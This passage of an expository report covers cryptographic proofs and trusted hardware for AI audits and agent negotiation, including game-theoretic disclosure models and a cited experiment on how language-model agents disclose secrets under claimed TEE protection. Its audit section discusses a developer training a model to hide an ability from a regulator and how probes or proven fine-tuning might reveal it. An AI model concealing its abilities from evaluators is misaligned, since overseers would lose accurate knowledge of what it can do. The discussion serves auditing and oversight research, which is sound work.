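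The noise in this example protects the result on each question. It does not hide the model's overall performance, which the laboratory wants to know. It also does not protect the weights, since a small change to them could affect many answers at once.

### Comparison with full transparency

The table compares publishing a model's weights with proving selected facts about a model that customers can use only through the company's service.

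| Risk | Publishing the weights | Proving selected facts |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Everyone gets a permanent copy | The proofs reveal none, but answers may allow partial recovery or imitation |
| Discovery of weaknesses | Attackers can study the model's internals unnoticed and without limit | Attackers must send requests that the company can monitor, but proven results may show them where to look |
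| Exposure of training data | Anyone can search for memorised text indefinitely | The same searches are possible through the service, within its limits |
| Exposure of trade secrets | The architecture becomes public, but most of the training method does not | The architecture is usually public, and a proof of training may reveal the method too |

Selected proofs clearly help keep a model's weights secret. They are less effective at hiding its weaknesses, because some proofs help attackers find them. For example, if a loan applicant's FairProof certificate covers only a small region, a slight change to the application might reverse the decision.

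A proof of training with a public procedure reveals more about the training method than publishing the weights would. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' ZkAudit also publishes a separate commitment for each training example, so outsiders can count the examples. The design from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the procedure private, but the auditor's devices read the traffic between the company's machines before hashing it. This traffic can include weights, so the company must be sure that the devices keep only the hashes.

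### Deciding who may learn what

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues argue that people should decide who may learn what, and for which purpose, instead of choosing between secrecy and openness. They divide the problem into five parts:

- Input privacy lets people compute with information they cannot see. Zero-knowledge proofs, MPC and TEEs can provide this for the company's weights.
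- Output privacy limits what people can infer about the inputs from the result. This requires measures such as coarse answers or differential privacy.
- Input verification shows that the inputs are what the company says they are. Publishers' signatures on licensed books are an example.
- Output verification shows that the result is correct, which is the main purpose of a proof.
- Flow governance settles who can approve a new question or change the rules. In Google's trial with outside evaluators, both sides had to approve the code before it ran.

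In the running example, these parts suggest different rules for different people. Customers might learn only that the model answering them passed the test. The laboratory could receive the score, and a regulator could receive separate scores for weapons and cyberattacks. The rules also have to cover what these people tell each other. If the laboratory and the regulator each receive a score for overlapping sets of questions, they can share their scores and subtract one from the other, as a single observer could.

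### Black-box audits and internal values

Casper, Ezell and colleagues would not consider a proven test score enough for a serious audit. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), they argue that auditors who see only a model's answers can easily miss failures or misunderstand their causes. Auditors with access to the weights and internal values can search for failures more efficiently, study how the model reaches its answers, and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents about how the developer built and tested the system.

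Proofs can cover internal values as well as answers. Researchers sometimes use a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a layer's activations whether, for example, the model treats a request as harmful. The company could prove the probe's result for every test question with little extra computation. But each model needs its own probe, and a company that fitted the probe itself could choose one that always gives reassuring results. The laboratory could instead supply labelled examples and require a proof that the company trained the probe on them. Many probes are logistic regressions, which proofs of training could already handle in 2023.

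The activations themselves must stay hidden. If the laboratory saw the exact inputs and outputs of a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix for 4,096 tokens, it could usually calculate every weight in the matrix. Four requests of 1,024 tokens would supply enough tokens.

Proving the result of a search for failures is harder. If the search finds a prompt that makes the model misbehave, one proof of inference confirms it. To show that the search found nothing, the company must prove that it carried out every step. Suppose a search takes 500 steps per question and each step takes as long to prove as three forward passes. At FlashProve's 9 GPU seconds per pass, the proof would take nearly 4 GPU hours per question, or about 115 GPU days for all 738.

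A proof could also help a regulator who suspects that the company has trained its model to hide an ability. The regulator would choose a dataset and a number of training steps, and the company would prove that the model still scores badly after that training. With VeriLoRA, proving 1,000 steps for a model with 13 billion weights would take about three days on one GPU. An evaluator with the weights would try many datasets and settings, choosing each one based on the last result, but with proofs every attempt would take days and reveal another result.

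Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work in secure facilities, or through interfaces that let them study a model without copying it. A TEE could similarly run the auditors' own code beside the weights and release only approved results. The auditors could explore the model much faster than with proofs, but they would have to trust the hardware, and the company would still need to limit what the approved results reveal.

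## What proving one fact changes between strategic parties

A proof can change how the other side behaves as well as what it knows. This matters when two companies let AI agents negotiate for them, because each side may want evidence that the other has the money it offers or will keep a promise. People mostly rely on reputation and courts for this. A computer program can offer stronger evidence, because the other side can read its code and see what it will do.

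### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that two selfish players can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if their programs can read each other's code. In one example, two programmers each decide whether to share disk space with the public. Each earns *a* if both share and *d* if neither does. If only one shares, that player earns *b* and the other earns *c*, where *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*.

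Suppose these payoffs are c = 5, a = 3, d = 1 and b = 0. A player who refuses gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player does not refuse, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player does. Both players therefore refuse and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if neither refused.

Now suppose each player submits a program, and both choose this one: "If the other program has the same text as this one, share; otherwise refuse." The texts match, so both share and earn 3. If one player switches to a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other program refuses and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form an equilibrium. Two programs that always refuse are also an equilibrium, so letting the programs read each other makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

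For AI agents, each side could publish a hash of its program and later use a proof of inference to show that this program chose its action. But if each program shares only with an exact copy of itself, one extra space or changed weight makes two equally cooperative programs refuse. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this. With a small probability ε it shares unconditionally, and otherwise it simulates the other program's response and copies it. Two such programs simulate each other in turn, but with ε = 0.01 the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The last level shares, and every earlier level copies it. A player whose program always refuses would earn only 1.04 on average against this program.

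### What a buyer gains by reading the seller's program

Suppose a seller's agent will accept any price of 60 or more, and the good is worth 100 to the buyer. Any price in between benefits both, and their gains add up to 40. If the buyer's agent can read the seller's program, it finds the minimum price, offers 60 and gains the whole 40. If only the seller's agent can read the buyer's program, it asks for 100.

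Secure multi-party computation could compare the two numbers and reveal only that a deal is possible. The buyer wouldn't learn the seller's minimum, so the two could share the gain. But the parties must limit how often they run the comparison, as with yes-or-no proofs about a test score, or the buyer could find the minimum by entering a series of made-up values.

The computation could also set the price halfway between the two numbers, at 80. But then the seller has a reason to exaggerate, because entering 90 instead of 60 raises the price to 95. If the good is worth only 80 to the buyer, the same exaggeration prevents a deal that would have created a gain of 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, no bargaining procedure can always avoid such losses without an outside subsidy when both sides keep their values private.

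A different procedure removes the buyer's reason to lie. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) recalls how Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for a poem. He gave a lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher for an offer. If the offer reached the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum, so he gained nothing by offering less than the poem was worth. However, the lawyer told the publisher the minimum.

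Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with a commitment. The seller commits to a price, say 80, before the buyer states what the good is worth to it, so the seller cannot raise the price in response. If the buyer says 100, the seller opens the commitment and sells for 80. If the buyer says 70, the seller proves in zero knowledge that the committed price is higher and reveals nothing else. Canetti and colleagues show that similar protocols exist for auctions and other sets of rules, and that the seller can prove that hidden rules reward honest bids.

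The price may still reveal the seller's costs. If the seller thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, the most profitable price for a good that costs it 60 is (100 + 60)/2 = 80. A buyer who knows how the seller reasons can work out the cost of 60 from the price of 80. The fixed price also rules out some useful deals, such as one with a buyer who values the good at 70.

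### Revealing a secret only if the other side does

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models players who choose in advance what they will reveal and to whom. Each player has private information, called its type, such as a seller's minimum price. Each player submits a device, a rule that sets the player's action and who may learn its type, depending on the other players' devices. A player can withhold its type but cannot show a false one.

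The main theorem uses devices that all follow the same plan. If the other players use the agreed devices, reveal the type to them and carry out the agreed action. If one player uses a different device, reveal nothing to that player and punish it. Player j has no reason to switch devices if, for each of its possible types,

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ)].

xⱼ(tⱼ) is the payoff player j expects from the agreement when its type is tⱼ. The right side is the highest payoff it could expect from any action aⱼ while the other players carry out the punishment τ. The other players may share their types with one another to coordinate the punishment, but player j does not learn them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the outcomes that can be equilibria are exactly the achievable ones that meet this condition.

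These outcomes include deals that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out when the parties cannot verify each other's values. In the bargaining example, the seller's device can reveal 60, the buyer's device can reveal 100, and the two can settle on 80. If the buyer instead submits a device that always offers the lowest acceptable price, the seller's device reveals nothing. If the seller had disclosed its value unconditionally, the buyer would already know it was 60.

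DiGiovanni and Clifton also consider two countries on the brink of war over a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war would cost each country 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so it will accept a share of at least 0.5 if strong and at least 0.1 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that the army is strong. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 if the army is weak and expects 0.3 from war if it is strong, for an average of 0.75. If it offers 0.5, it keeps only 0.5. It therefore offers 0.1, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

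Country 2 could invite inspectors to see its strong army, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 1 would then offer 0.5, which is no better than what country 2 expects from war, so country 2 keeps the inspectors out. With conditional devices, country 2 can admit the inspectors on the condition that country 1's device offers a strong opponent 0.6 and never attacks the weak point. Country 1 then keeps 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it expects from war, and country 2 gets 0.6 instead of 0.5.

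A zero-knowledge proof might solve part of this problem more simply, by showing that the army is strong without revealing the weak point. It would not help the seller in the earlier example, because the buyer can exploit the proved fact itself, the minimum of 60.

### Which parts cryptography can supply

A commitment can fix each side's device, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that the device meets the agreed conditions. MPC can then run both devices on the hidden types and output only the resulting actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest MPC as one implementation. Another is a sealed box in which copies of the agents inspect each other. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something it should not.

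They also give a program that, like Oesterheld's, does not require exact copies. A player who switches to another program can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of u when ε = 0.01.

The model assumes that the submitted device controls what the player does. Proving that a program chose peace does not ensure that an army will obey it. The assumption is easier to satisfy when the program itself carries out the action, for example by paying from an account that nobody else can use.

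The model also assumes that types can be verified. An inspector can sign a report on an army's strength, and the proof can use that signature. But a minimum price depends partly on what the seller wants, and there may be nothing to check it against. The seller can commit to a minimum of 90 when it would accept 60, and every later proof will still be valid.

Exchanging secrets fairly is also difficult, because when two parties run MPC, the one that gets its result first may stop before the other gets anything. The two sides also need compatible devices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical and make their commitments incompatible.

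### When silence counts as bad news

If a company can easily prove a fact but doesn't, others may infer that the fact is false. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie. If it promises at least six apples in a box, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If it says nothing, they assume the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion and calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

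Suppose that three AI companies have models that refuse 90%, 50% and 40% of dangerous requests, and that customers pay one dollar for each percentage point they expect. If no company proves its score, customers pay each the average, $60. The best company therefore proves its score to get $90. Customers now know that a silent company has a score of 50 or 40, so they pay $45. The middle company then proves its score to get $50, and customers pay the remaining company $40. Through this process, called unravelling, all three scores become known, although no law required the companies to reveal them.

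Unravelling can stop early if proofs are expensive. If each proof costs $12, the middle company would have $38 left after proving its score, which is less than even the worst company gets. It stays silent, and customers pay each of the two silent companies $45. The best company still proves its score and keeps $78. FlashProve's cost would do little to stop unravelling, since proving the answers to a 738-question test takes less than two GPU hours. Having to serve an integer version of the model might deter companies more.

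Customers also cannot draw firm conclusions from a company's silence if they don't know whether it can prove its score. Suppose half of the companies at each level cannot, perhaps because no proof system supports their type of model. If only the best companies with working proofs use them, the average score among silent companies is (90 + 50 + 50 + 40 + 40)/5 = 54, so a company with a score of 50 earns more by staying silent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives a similar example from finance, in which someone with a poor trading record can present only the later part and pretend the record is shorter.

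A party may also stay silent to protect a second secret, like the weak point in the war example. A company might refuse to prove its score because the proof would reveal its architecture. If a zero-knowledge proof can hide the architecture, the company can no longer give this reason, so better privacy can increase the pressure to disclose the score.

Unravelling also requires that someone gains by proving the truth. If a buyer proves that a good is worth 100 to it, the seller may charge 100. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) show in *From Design to Disclosure* that the equilibria in such cases range from silence to full disclosure. In some of these equilibria, insurance customers who can disclose their risks do worse than they would if disclosure were impossible. In 2008 the US Congress prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. AI companies and their customers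 could similarly agree not to use certain facts in their negotiations.

In practice, sellers sometimes withhold information. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association opposed a rule requiring Los Angeles County restaurants to display their hygiene grades. It would have had little reason to object if nearly all restaurants already displayed them.

### Threats that the other side can verify

The punishments that support cooperation in these models are threats, and a player can also use a provable threat to demand more. Tennenholtz's second theorem says that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least

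vᵢ = min max uᵢ.

This is the most that player i can secure when the others act to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the disk-space game, it is 1 for each player. In one outcome that meets the condition, the first player always shares and the second shares half the time. On average, the first earns 1.5 and the second earns 4. If the second player can commit first and prove that it will refuse to share on any other terms, the first is better off accepting 1.5 than getting 1.

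Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *NDAI Agreements* that a buyer can make a similar threat by limiting its agent's budget. Suppose the buyer who values the good at 100 proves that its agent cannot pay more than 65. The seller would rather take 65 than keep a good worth 60 to it, so the buyer gains 35 instead of the 20 it would get from an even split. The buyer can prove the limit in zero knowledge, without revealing that it values the good at 100.

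The threat can profit the buyer even if it prevents some deals. If the seller's minimum is equally likely to be 60 or 80, an even split gives the buyer 20 or 10, an average of 15. A limit of 65 gives the buyer 35 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 17.5. But the two sides' average combined gain falls from 30 to 20. If the seller has also proved that its agent cannot accept less than 95, there will be no deal.

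Stephenson and colleagues suggest some defences. When the good is information, a seller who discovers the limit can offer only part of that information. The two sides can also agree to inspect each other's budgets before they negotiate.

### Negotiation inside trusted hardware

An inventor must describe an idea to sell it, but the investor could then use it without paying. The main proposal in *NDAI Agreements* is to have their agents negotiate inside a TEE, where the inventor's agent can reveal everything. If the agents agree, the program releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise it deletes the whole conversation.

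In the model, the invention is worth ω with the investor's help, and the inventor can earn α₀ω on their own. If the two split the extra value evenly, the price is ω(1 + α₀)/2. With ω = 100 and α₀ = 0.6, the price is 80. Without the TEE, the inventor would reveal nothing and earn 60, and the investor would earn nothing.

Stephenson and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this to zero-knowledge proofs of selected facts. First, the buyer has to know what to ask. A buyer who wants a forklift might demand proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds while using little petrol, and find out after paying that it is an elephant. Second, the proved fact may itself be valuable. During the Second World War, news that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have saved rival programmes from pursuing dead ends.

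The TEE must be secure enough for the secret it holds. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each colluding provider has a probability p of exposing the theft and faces a penalty C, theft does not pay as long as

ω ≤ k · C · (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ.

With k = 3 and p = 0.5, the limit is 21 times the penalty. These results are purely theoretical and assume that the agents mostly follow their instructions. A budget cap reduces the damage if the buyer's agent offers too much by mistake.

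*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models would reveal more when they had evidence of such protection. In 2,000 runs, ten models played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question about ten inventions. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
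| No TEE | 0.303 |
| It is running in a TEE | 0.445 |
| It is running in a TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is running in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. Their responses to a successful attestation varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 71%. In an earlier experiment with the strategy game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in a protected setting formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that could not.

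The experiment did not use a real TEE, and a software tool returned the attestation. A dishonest host could have supplied the same result, so a model that ignored it was not necessarily wrong. An agent's owner could instead check the attestation with ordinary software and then tell the agent what it may reveal. Each test was a single reply, so the experiment does not show how two agents would bargain.

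### Proofs between agents

ARIA's nearly £50 million *Scaling Trust* programme aims to let AI agents coordinate, negotiate and verify facts on people's behalf. Short exploratory projects ended in February 2026, the same month ARIA invited larger ones in its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026). Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*, lists funding of £100,000 to £3 million per team and a deadline of 31 October 2026, so some of the work has barely started. Innovate UK Business Connect also advertised a contract of up to £10 million to build an arena for open competitions that test AI systems.

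Other projects focus on proving facts about an agent's actions. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2025) proposes records of an agent's actions that others can verify without trusting the machine's operator. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would let an agent prove, before acting, that a hidden policy permits the action. A buyer's agent could use this to show that it is allowed to offer 80 without revealing that its owner would pay up to 100.

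In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove an agent's whole run, including the results it received from outside tools. Without proof of those results, a dishonest provider could run the right model but feed it false search results. They tested the system on a 512-token record from GPT-2 and on one real run of a coding assistant, which took about 100 seconds to prove. Each test covered a single agent, with no second agent bargaining against it.
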